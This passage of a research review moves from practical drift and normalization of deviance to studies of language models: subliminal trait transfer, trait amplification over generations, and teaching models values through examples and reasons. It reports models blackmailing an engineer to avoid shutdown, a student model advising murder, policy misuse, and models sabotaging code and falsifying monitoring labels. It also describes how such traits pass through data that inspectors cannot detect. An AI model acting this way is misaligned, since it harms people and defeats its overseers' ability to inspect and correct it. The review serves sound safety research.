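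Written orders barred aircraft from entering the area before fighters had searched it for enemies, but helicopters routinely went in first. Aircraft were also supposed to switch to a particular radio frequency and identification code inside the area. The helicopter crews had got used to keeping the ones they used outside it, and so had the controllers in a radar plane got used to letting them. These habits suited the crews and controllers, since helicopters flew low, landed often and had little to do with the fighters. But the fighter pilots expected everyone else to follow the written orders. They couldn't hear the helicopters, got no proper reply to their electronic signal, and mistook them for Iraqi aircraft.

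Snook calls this *practical drift*, in which local practice slowly moves away from the written procedure. It is most dangerous when groups that normally work apart suddenly depend on one another, because each knows its own shortcuts but assumes the others still follow the procedure. A new rule might not have helped much, because the old rules would have prevented the accident if everyone had followed them or had known who wasn't following them.

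### Looking back from a disaster

*A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) covers 33 papers that apply Vaughan's idea to dangerous work such as surgery, oil refining, railways and firefighting. The same factors recur: pressure to produce, badly designed procedures or equipment, leaders who tolerate shortcuts, a workplace culture that accepts risk, and a lack of bad consequences. People also become used to danger and fail to respond to early warnings. In one study, train drivers could spend a whole journey passing caution signals, so the signals stopped working as warnings. Some hospital staff disconnected monitors before a patient had fully woken from anaesthesia, because the operating room had to be ready for the next patient.

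These similarities are weaker evidence than they look. Most of the papers discuss the concept or reconstruct cases from existing records, and 21 of them rely on secondary data. Only one person coded the papers for the review, and nobody has tested the resulting model. Authors who use Vaughan's idea to interpret an accident are likely to find the factors she described.

The evidence also suffers from selection bias, because investigators study an organization closely after a disaster, when they already know which of its many oddities mattered. Suppose 90 percent of workplaces drift from their written procedures and this has no effect on accidents. Investigators would still find drift at 90 percent of the workplaces that had accidents. To show that drift is dangerous, researchers would have to compare these workplaces with others that drifted without harm, or that noticed the drift and corrected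 it, but investigators seldom study those.

Hindsight can also make events look simpler than they were. According to the more detailed record from 1986, NASA moved the booster joint in 1982 from a category that assumed a working backup to its most critical category, although some later documents kept the old label. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board says instead that NASA downgraded the joint. The board also objects that Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette was possible only in hindsight, since someone who plays that game knows he may die. The objection fairly describes what managers felt, but Feynman's warning about relying on past success didn't require hindsight, and an engineer could have given it in 1984.

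Records made before an accident are more useful than those made afterward. Sedlar and colleagues cite a study in which Robin Dillon and others counted the problems reported on shuttle missions over time and found that reports declined before both disasters. Dillon's team thought people had stopped reporting things that no longer seemed strange. Reports could also have declined partly because engineers had fixed some of the problems, so repairs need to be counted too.

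Some departures from written procedures are not mistakes. Some of the clinicians in the papers that Sedlar and colleagues reviewed skipped steps because they thought these caused patients discomfort for no benefit, and they may sometimes have been right. A review of this kind would be unlikely to include a hospital that dropped a useless check ten years ago and whose patients did just as well afterwards.

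## Language models trained on the outputs of earlier models

Language model researchers can build a chain of successors, measure each one, and then repeat the process with one thing changed, whereas accident investigators have to reconstruct from old records how a standard declined.

A language model uses a huge set of numbers, called weights, to turn text into probabilities for the next word. Developers first train it on an enormous collection of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller set of examples. Training changes the weights a little at a time so that the model gives a higher probability to text like what it is trained on.

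*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways that text from earlier models gets into this process. Developers use models to generate training text in bulk, refine a model on its own answers, or fine-tune a new model on answers from a finished one. Model-written text can also get in by accident, because text collected from the web increasingly includes it. An older model may also rank a newer model's answers, which affects which answers the newer model trains on. When one model's outputs serve as training data for another, the first is called the teacher model and the second the student model.

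### Owls in lists of numbers

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a student model can acquire a trait that its training data never mentions. The researchers instructed a model to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers such as 285, 574, 384. They discarded every answer that didn't fit a strict numerical format. Then they fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the remaining answers, without the instruction about owls. Finally, they asked the copy questions such as what its favourite animal was.

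Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that a student model trained on numbers written by a teacher model named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60 percent of the time. A student whose teacher had no favourite named the same animal or tree 12 percent of the time, so training on numbers doesn't by itself explain the result. Cloud and colleagues call the effect subliminal learning. They also found it when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step solutions to maths problems.

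Some of their teachers were misaligned: they tended to act or advise in ways their developers didn't want, such as recommending harm. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from one such teacher's lists, but the student still gave harmful answers. In another experiment, they kept only maths solutions that were correct and showed no sign of misalignment. Students of the misaligned teacher still became misaligned, unlike students of normal teachers. One student responded to a complaint about a husband with the line that Live Science used as its headline, *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*.

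Someone who inspected the training data would probably have approved it. Cloud and colleagues read many examples and found no sign of the traits. They also asked other language models to look for the traits, and gave a model the data to read instead of training it on the data. Neither method reliably detected the traits.

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Owls* that traits more complicated than a favourite animal can also pass from teacher to student, though incompletely. They trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on numbers the teacher generated answered in French for fewer than a quarter of such prompts, but never for prompts with a man's name.

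### Why the starting model matters

In the original experiments, traits passed reliably only between models with a common origin. Numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, affected a student built from GPT-4.1 nano but not one built from Qwen2.5, another company's model. Traits did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same earlier version. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, published in *Nature* in April 2026, states that the starting models must be the same or "behaviourally matched".

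Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. If teacher and student start with the same weights, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever those outputs are about. A toy model with only two weights, a and b, gives the idea:

owl score = a  
number score = a + b

Both weights start at 0 in the teacher and the student. Training the teacher to favour owls raises its a to 1, which also raises its number score to 1. The student then trains only to match that number score of 1. The two weights contribute equally to the score, so training raises each of them to 0.5. This raises the student's owl score to 0.5 as well, although it never trained on owls.

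If the student is instead a different model whose owl score is a − b, the same training again raises both weights to 0.5, but the owl score stays at 0. The numbers carry information about owls only for a student whose owl score and numbers depend on the weights in the same way.

Real models have billions of weights and take thousands of training steps, so the theorem can't predict how much of a trait will pass. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied the mechanism in these models and found that the instruction to love an animal acts much like a steering vector, a fixed pattern added to a model's internal activity to shift its behaviour. When they removed this pattern from the teacher while it generated numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. For four animals, including raccoons and frogs, adding the pattern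 directly had no effect on the model's answers, and those preferences didn't pass through numbers either.

The mechanism of subliminal learning isn't settled. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* reports that student models imitated a steering vector when the researchers had applied one to the teacher, but not when the teacher had only received an instruction.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) showed in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a common origin isn't strictly necessary. They trained many pairs of small models on numbers and compared the students with control students. When teacher and student were copies of one model, 97 percent of the students became more likely than any control student to name the teacher's animal, and the typical gain over a student's own control was about 35 percentage points. When the models had started from different weights and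 read their training text in a different order, 19 percent did, and the typical gain was 0.8 points.

In a second method, which developers increasingly use, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each next word. A common origin did not consistently help the preference pass this way. The transfer is easier to explain than when the student learns from numbers, because the teacher's probabilities cover animal names even when the text contains none. Tang and colleagues tested a version that used only the teacher's most likely words, and much less of the preference passed when they left out animal names.

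### Ten generations

These experiments stop after one student, but Vo and colleagues continued for ten generations. They trained a model to favour owls, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on numbers that the owl-favouring model generated. Each student then generated the numbers used to train the next fresh copy. They ran three such chains. The initial teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. The rate fell to 55.6 percent in the first generation of students and 21.1 percent in the tenth. The original model mentioned owls in none of 300 answers.

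After the first generation, the share that each generation kept was therefore about:

r = (21.1 / 55.6)^(1/9) ≈ 0.90

If every generation had lost as much of the trait as the first, only about 0.3 percent of it would have been left by the tenth. But Vo and colleagues chose two of their three teachers because those two produced plenty of usable numbers, so a typical chain might lose the trait faster.

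The trait could also survive without showing up in an ordinary test. The models had trained with a standard instruction at the start of every conversation. When the researchers left it out, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but their internal activity still differed from the original model's in the same direction as the owl-loving teachers' did. When the researchers added a tenth-generation model's difference to the original model's activity, the original mentioned owls, even without the instruction.

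In the experiment above, the training data never showed the trait. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) let models pass on seven traits in ordinary text: mystical bliss, superstitious optimism, hopelessness, flattery of the user, contempt for humanity, pessimism about Nvidia shares, and misalignment in the form of reckless financial advice. They gave a model one of these traits, collected its answers to everyday questions, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them. Then they repeated the step with the new model's answers. Another language model scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100.

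The traits mostly persisted or faded. With enough examples, mystical bliss stayed roughly constant for at least 20 cycles. With few examples, small accidents mattered a great deal. In one set of runs, superstitious optimism grew stronger over the cycles when there were 24 initial examples, but had almost vanished by the sixth cycle when there were 26.

Roe and colleagues counted a trait as amplified if its score rose at least 15 points above the first trained model's in the fourth cycle or later. When models wrote free-form documents instead of answers, amplification occurred in 12 of 270 runs. They also tried to reproduce cases of amplification from the question-and-answer experiments. This succeeded in 43 of 170 attempts when they kept the same first model but made new random choices afterwards, and in only 1 of 170 when they retrained the first model too.

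Amplified models also tended to break down. One of the most optimistic models eventually produced little except lucky emojis. A developer would almost certainly notice that, but could much more easily miss a moderate trait that stays constant for 20 cycles.

### Training a model to prefer its own answers

Developers also train models on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Roe and colleagues simulated users who always prefer the newest version by taking the preferred answers from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original. When they kept training the same model this way, bliss and superstitious optimism reliably grew, and the answers usually stayed fairly coherent. Contempt for humanity grew moderately, and misalignment hardly grew at all.

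When each cycle restarted from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared. In the one exception, the scores stopped rising after the second cycle. Suppose one round of preference training adds 5 points to a trait. After six rounds, a model that keeps its changes has gained 30 points, while one that restarts from the original each time has gained only about 5, because it has had only the latest round.

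Keeping the changes wasn't enough to cause amplification, though. The researchers found no clear case of amplification when they repeatedly trained one model to imitate its own documents, without pairs of answers. A model trained by imitation copies a target, and the copy is usually about the same or a little weaker. Preference training also pushes the model away from the rejected answers, and these pushes can add up.

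Every round used the original model, but only as the source of answers to avoid. This pushed the model being trained further from the original, whereas an inspector uses a fixed standard to pull people back.

Selection by a judge can have a similar effect without any pairs. Suppose a model writes six answers that score 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 for flattery, an average of 50. If a judge keeps the two most flattering, the next model trains on examples that average 90. If the judge chose without regard to flattery, the kept answers would average 50 over many such selections. If all six answers score 50, selection can't change the average in that round.

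The change therefore depends on how much the answers vary and how closely the judge's preferences correlate with the trait. If the friendliest answers also tend to be the most flattering, a judge who looks for friendliness will also select for flattery, even without preferring it. Roe and colleagues think flattery is a likely candidate for amplification in real products, since users may consistently prefer answers that agree with them.

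### Whether repeated changes lead to misalignment

The alignment drift hypothesis is that an AI system modified many times will tend to become misaligned, even if it began aligned and no single change did much harm. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) calls it "intent drift" when successive updates move a system's priorities away from its intended goals.

One argument for the hypothesis is that developers can usually measure how well a model solves problems more easily than whether it has good priorities, so they may keep a change that improves its problem-solving but worsens its priorities. Bad priorities could also spread through subliminal learning. Live Science quotes a warning by Cloud and colleagues that a model misaligned at any point in development might pass the misalignment on to later versions through its data.

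Changes without a common direction partly cancel, but they can still misalign a system, because it can be misaligned in many different ways. In the first section's arithmetic, random errors added up to about 50 units after a hundred steps. Correction reduces the departure much more than cancellation does. If developers reversed half of the total departure after every step, the system would typically stay within about 3 units. The hypothesis then depends less on the number of modifications than on whether anyone has kept the original standard and can measure the departure from it.

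Developers may lose that standard if they revise the judge along with the model. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* points out that revising an evaluator on outputs it selected earlier may reinforce its blind spots. It also cautions that experiments where training changed a model's wider behaviour don't by themselves show drift over successive updates. Roe and colleagues followed successive updates and mostly found no growth. Their work counts against the idea that errors always compound when models train on model outputs, but it supports a narrower worry about repeated preference training. They used small sets of examples and short conversations, so the results might differ in a large developer's training.

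The evidence from systems that revise themselves is also mixed. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) describes 54 self-improvement experiments with six models, in which a shared core of values persisted. Runs with the fewest restrictions were the most likely to stabilize, but a system could stabilize around a bad value. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) reports on programming agents that were given different written values, which some of them could edit. A preliminary reading found that the edited statements became longer and more specific to the task, and that the agents' performance became more alike. This looks like a pull towards whatever the task rewards, though similar scores don't show that the agents' values converged.

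Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Target*, tested models that companies had released. They gave the same questions about truthfulness, fairness and safety to three generations from each of four open model families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). Scores changed by an average of 8 percentage points between neighbouring generations, when chance alone would have produced about 2.2. Of the 40 changes, 19 were for the worse. One Qwen model scored 51.3 percent on truthfulness, and its successor scored 24.7 percent.

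These results show no overall decline, since fairness and safety scores tended to rise while truthfulness fell. They also can't show what one generation inherited from another, because the companies changed the training text, the fine-tuning and sometimes the size of the model between releases, and most of the tests were adapted from the usual ones. Even if two generations had shared a flaw, both might have picked it up from the same web pages. Selection caused a similar problem in the studies of where doctors trained.

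### How far the comparison with people goes

A shared starting model does some of what human nature does in a tradition. A six-year-old can learn the rules of cooties from a few frightened classmates because she already knows what fear and disgust are like, and a student model can respond to faint patterns in numbers because it started from the same model as its teacher. The starting model also resembles the natural level in the moving-light experiments, where estimates fell towards what people see without prompting. In Vo's chains, each successor began as a copy of a model that didn't mention owls, and the rate of owl mentions fell towards zero.

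But people share their nature with everyone they might learn from, while developers choose a starting model and can replace it. If they train one model continuously, each round starts from the model the last round produced, not from an unmodified one that might resist the change. People's shared nature also mainly helps them understand one another, whereas two copies of a model can pass on a preference through numbers that mean nothing to a reader. Tang's results suggest that quite different models can sometimes do this too.

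Developers can copy a model's weights exactly, which no master or abbot could do with his own habits. Medieval reformers who wanted to live by Benedict's Rule had the text but could not bring back any of his monks. A developer who has kept the original model can run it again and compare its answers with its successor's, or restart from it, as Roe and colleagues did. However, exact copying preserves any unnoticed fault and spreads it to every copy in use. Copying the weights also doesn't help much when the successor is a new and larger model, because the old weights won't fit it. Developers may then pass on the old model's behaviour through training data, which doesn't copy it exactly.

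Human teachers also pass on things without noticing, as Polanyi's master does to his apprentice, but someone watching the master work can sometimes spot them. Oskar Hollinsworth of the research group FAR.AI, who reviewed the owl experiments for *Nature*, described a stranger case to Live Science, in which a professor talks only about basket weaving in class but drinks and gambles at home. His students become addicted to alcohol and gambling. They would have had no way of learning these habits from him, yet the student models acquired their traits in roughly this way.

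So an inspector can't rely on reading the teacher model's outputs. Cloud and colleagues recommend checking where models and their training data came from, and some evidence suggests that a model's origins can be checked after the fact. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) followed thirteen public models and their descendants, and found that signs of a known teacher remained in their answers through all later training.

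Inspectors can also examine a model's internals, whereas a visitor inspecting an abbey could not examine a monk's mind. Vo and colleagues found a model's preference for owls this way after it had disappeared from the model's answers, but they had put the preference there themselves and knew to ask about animals.

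## Language models taught by examples, by principles and by reasons

A new model can acquire a preference for owls without anyone intending it. Developers also pass on values deliberately, and they must decide whether to write down what a successor should value, show it examples of good conduct, or do both. An AI system that designed its own successor would face the same choice.

### Why a designer might prefer one explicit goal

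Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory in 2022 to explain where human values come from. When a baby happens to get a mouthful of juice, the pleasure strengthens whatever led to it, so the baby is more likely to reach for juice the next time it sees some. Pope and Turner call the result a shard, a tendency to act a certain way in situations like those where doing so was rewarded before. In their view, an adult's values are a large collection of shards. A man's concern for his friends may guide him when one of them is in trouble but hardly affect him while he fills in a tax return. Pope and Turner expected training to give AI systems values with a similar structure, but the theory remains speculative for both people and AI.

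Suppose an AI system with such values designs a successor. Conflicting dispositions can waste resources. The system might pay $10 to move some files to a faster server when it is working on speed, and $10 to move them back when it is working on security. After five round trips, it has spent $100 and the files are where they started. A designer can prevent this by fixing how much security to give up for a given gain in speed. If it fixes every such trade-off consistently, it has a single scale for ranking outcomes, and it can make a high score on that scale the successor's explicit goal. A stated goal is also easier to check, and it can carry over to a new kind of system that can't use the old weights.

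A system that designs its successor could fail to pass on many of its values. Design work would rarely trigger a disposition to respond to a frightened child, so the designer might leave it out. Scoring values on a single scale can also force trade-offs that the old system never made. If a successor earns one point for every dollar it saves and 100 points for every safety warning it gives, it will skip any warning that costs more than $100.

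The pressure towards one goal may be weaker than this argument implies. A habit of not reversing recent decisions without new information would also keep the files in one place, with no need for an overall scale. A system that cares about several things also has a reason to preserve all of them.

A designer can pass on a disposition without stating it by training a successor on the old model's outputs or judgments. The successor can acquire tendencies that nobody has described, and some traits pass even through data unrelated to them. This training can preserve what a written goal would omit, but it can also pass on faults, as apprenticeship can.

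### Contradictions in written specifications

Developers write down much of what they want from their models. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a document it calls a constitution. Such texts leave gaps, because no rule can fully specify how to apply it, and their requirements can also conflict.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for such conflicts on a large scale. They took random pairs from more than 3,000 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations, and had language models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve IT costs. An assistant can't fully do what the user asks and also protect the company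 from a bad decision.

Zhang and colleagues put more than 300,000 such requests to twelve models from four companies and scored how strongly each answer favoured each value. The models differed substantially in more than 70,000 cases. The researchers then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec, which they described as the only detailed public specification. The judges found fault with all five answers in 0.7 percent of cases where the models largely agreed, and in 9.7 percent of cases where they disagreed most.

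Zhang and colleagues reason that if the specification allowed some answer to a request, five very different answers would probably include an acceptable one. When all five fail, the specification may be at fault, and the researchers report finding contradictory principles among these cases. All five answers might also fail because the models share a fault, since one company trained them all. Because the requests were designed to create conflicts, the percentages don't show how often ordinary users run into one.

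The judges were three language models, each given the whole specification. Any two agreed only about 70 percent of the time, often because they interpreted the same principle differently. Developers use models to judge whether training answers comply with a specification, so where the text is unclear, the successor learns the judge's interpretation. The Franciscans depended in a similar way on whichever pope interpreted their rule, but they knew what he had decided.

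### Good conduct with and without reasons

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional scenarios that tested for what it called agentic misalignment. The models worked as agents, meaning they could act through tools such as email. In one scenario, some models blackmailed an engineer after learning that he planned to shut them down and was having an affair.

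Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how Anthropic tried to correct this. They think the main cause was that Claude 4's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chat, so in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, including stories about dangerous AIs. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude. The original text thus seems to have set a default to which the model's behaviour returned wherever the later training didn't reach.

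The researchers generated thousands of scenarios much like the tests and collected answers in which the model did nothing wrong. Further training on these answers reduced misaligned behaviour only from 22 to 15 percent, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing people for crimes. The researchers then produced new answers by instructing the model to think carefully about its role, be open and respect established rules, and removed these instructions before training on the answers. The model refused to do harm in both sets, but more of the new answers explained the refusal in terms of ethics and values.

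| Further training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in test-like scenarios | about 30 million | 15% |
| Good conduct with reasons, in test-like scenarios | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The data in the last row looked quite unlike the tests. A user described a dilemma, such as when breaking a norm would help them reach a reasonable goal, and the assistant gave careful advice. The assistant had no tools and nothing at stake, yet 3 million tokens (the words and word fragments in which a model reads text) of this data worked as well as about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios.

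The model trained on advice also did better in a broader assessment of its conduct. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the tests, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in them. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Medical students who memorize phrases for an empathy exam may likewise pass it without treating patients any better.

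These results reflect both written principles and practice, because the examples included reasons and the constitution helped to shape the examples. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view. When the researchers left this step out, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 19 percent, hardly better than with no further training. Training on advice about other people's dilemmas was therefore not enough unless the advice was also good by the constitution's standards.

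We also can't be sure that the reasons caused all of the improvement. The instructions also told the model to be honest and to leave final decisions to humans, so the two sets of answers may have differed in other ways. Kutasov's procedure also resembles the owl experiments, so some of the improvement might have come from patterns unrelated to the stated reasons. Researchers could test this by having an unrelated model write the same kind of answers, or by removing only the reasons from existing answers.

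Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about admirable AIs, with narration that explained why the characters acted as they did. The best mixture cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning, which strengthens the answers that earn rewards. But models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. They had apparently learned what Claude believes better than they had adopted those beliefs as their own.

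### The same cheese, two different values

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) varied the explanation but kept the examples the same. They first trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences. One copy's documents attributed the preferences to valuing things that ordinary people can afford, while the other's attributed them to valuing American culture. The researchers then trained both copies on the same conversations, in which an assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie.

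The researchers next asked about topics unrelated to cheese. The first model tended to choose affordable art, transport and clothes, and the second took more pro-American positions on economics and culture. The conversations about cheese fitted both values, just as the first part of Wittgenstein's number series fitted both the teacher's and the pupil's reading of "+2". What a model had read beforehand influenced how it generalized from those conversations.

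Li and colleagues call this method model spec midtraining because it comes between a model's original training and its fine-tuning. They also tried it on the tests of agentic misalignment, using documents that discussed why fear of being replaced can distort judgment and why good ends may not justify harmful means, and that drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Training on the documents and then on examples reduced misaligned behaviour from 68 to 5 percent in one Qwen model and from 54 to 7 percent in another. Training only on examples that included written reasoning reduced it to 48 and 14 percent. The advantage of adding the documents shrank as the number of examples grew, and in the second model, examples with reasoning eventually worked about as well without them.

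In another experiment, Li and colleagues compared three specifications built on the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third instead added detailed subrules to match the second's length. Both additions reduced misaligned behaviour. They also reduced what the researchers call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify harm. In one Qwen model, policy misuse fell from 20 percent with only the rules to 12 percent with subrules and 2 percent with explanations.

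English monks did something similar when they decided that chopped, precooked meat didn't count as meat. Explaining a rule makes such a reading harder to defend, because readers can check it against the rule's purpose. But the subrules helped too, and the experiment tested only one set of rules on one kind of misconduct, so it doesn't show that a developer should give up detailed rules.

### What outside researchers found

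Kutasov works at Anthropic, and Li and Zhang were in its fellowship programme. Most of this evidence therefore comes from one developer and its fellows, who shared methods, tests and in some cases supervisors.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) ran the closest independent check, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, and reproduced Li's main safety result. In their test, one Qwen model misbehaved 6 percent of the time after training on documents and examples, compared with 44 percent after training on examples alone.

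The cheese experiment held up less well. Documents praising America may make a model more pro-American whether or not it later learns about cheese, so the researchers looked for an effect of the combination beyond what each part does separately. If T is how strongly a model shows the value, that effect is:

T(both) − T(examples only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

Suppose a model favours American positions 40 percent of the time with no training, 50 percent after the documents, 45 percent after the cheese examples and 55 percent after both. The result is 55 − 45 − 50 + 40 = 0, so the two effects just add together. If the last figure were 70 percent, the result would be 15 points, and the documents would have changed what the model learned from the cheese examples.

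Baines and colleagues measured this for both values in six models. Six of the twelve results were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five showed no reliable effect. Llama gained 16 points for America and none for affordability. In three models, the documents about America had more effect without the cheese examples than with them. The team had to reconstruct some of Li's materials. They also mostly trained each model only once, so chance may account for part of the variation.

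They also built a harder test in an invented world, where an AI dispatcher assigns trading crews to voyages. One group of models was trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter that shares work fairly among qualified crews, and another on documents about dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. Both groups were then trained on 8,192 examples in which the two policies led to the same choice. When the policies later conflicted, the largest charter-trained model in this comparison followed the charter 90 percent of the time, and its counterpart trained on the cheapest-crew documents chose the cheapest crew 92 percent of the time.

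The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with ones in which the dispatcher broke the charter to save money. The charter-trained model now followed the charter only 13 percent of the time. This small change had a large effect because the other 98 percent of the examples fitted either policy, so the only examples that distinguished the two were ones that put profit first. Developers could easily let a few such examples into training by accident, and ordinary questions wouldn't reveal the damage, because in conversation the model could still describe the charter and endorsed it about as often as before.

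Similarly, the Iranian intern who kept quiet about a colleague's cruel nickname still held the principle but no longer acted on it. In a related reinforcement learning experiment, a model sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

Documents were also poor at teaching rules that the examples left out. Baines and colleagues gave models examples that covered five of the charter's seven clauses and described the other two only in the documents. The models followed the five clauses almost perfectly. One model followed the other two 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for a model that hadn't read about the charter, and a second did so 37 percent of the time, compared with 26. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked cases of those two clauses with general descriptions. The models had apparently learned partly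 from examples inside the documents.

These researchers acknowledge that their scenarios are simple and that developers may have better, unpublished methods. Their results on Li's safety tests were also less drastic. Replacing 2 percent of the good examples with bad ones raised misaligned behaviour from 6 to 31 percent in one Qwen model trained on the documents, but the same model reached 65 percent without that training. With 20 percent of the examples replaced, the model trained on the documents misbehaved as often as one without such training.

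Google DeepMind adapted both Anthropic methods to Gemini 3 Flash in June 2026. Training on examples improved the model's behavior on all four safety tests, to varying degrees. Training on documents helped on most, but only after many weeks of failed attempts, some of which badly damaged the model's abilities. Early versions could list the intended traits but did not yet reliably show them in conversation.

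The examples also taught unwanted habits. To teach the model when to ask for clarification, the team wrote examples in which it responded to vague requests with a question. Each example looked reasonable, but after training the model asked for clarification all the time, even when a user asked what 1 + 1 is. A person reading the examples one by one would have missed the problem, which was how often the pattern occurred. The team now has a language model search whole batches for repeated patterns before training.

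OpenAI's evidence is mixed. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports training one model on 230,000 fictional documents about well-behaved AIs and another on the same number about badly behaved ones. The two models differed on questions close to the documents, but they didn't differ consistently in realistic conversations, and their average scores as agents were about the same. The experiment came before both Anthropic studies and used different documents. It also deliberately left out safety training, so it doesn't test the combination of documents and good examples that worked best for Li.

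In a later OpenAI study, *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models through practice, rewarding them for showing beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The models behaved better on dozens of tests, including some outside the areas used for training, and the gains survived attempts to make the models misbehave. So consistent correction across a varied enough set of situations may be another way, besides explanation, to get good conduct to carry over to new situations. Kutasov's team also found that more varied training situations helped.

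None of these methods has solved the wider problem of harmful conduct by models. In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero on the original tests, but warned that this couldn't rule out harmful conduct in situations they hadn't thought to test. Two months later, Anthropic published four new case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels meant for monitoring AI systems, and coached whistleblowers.
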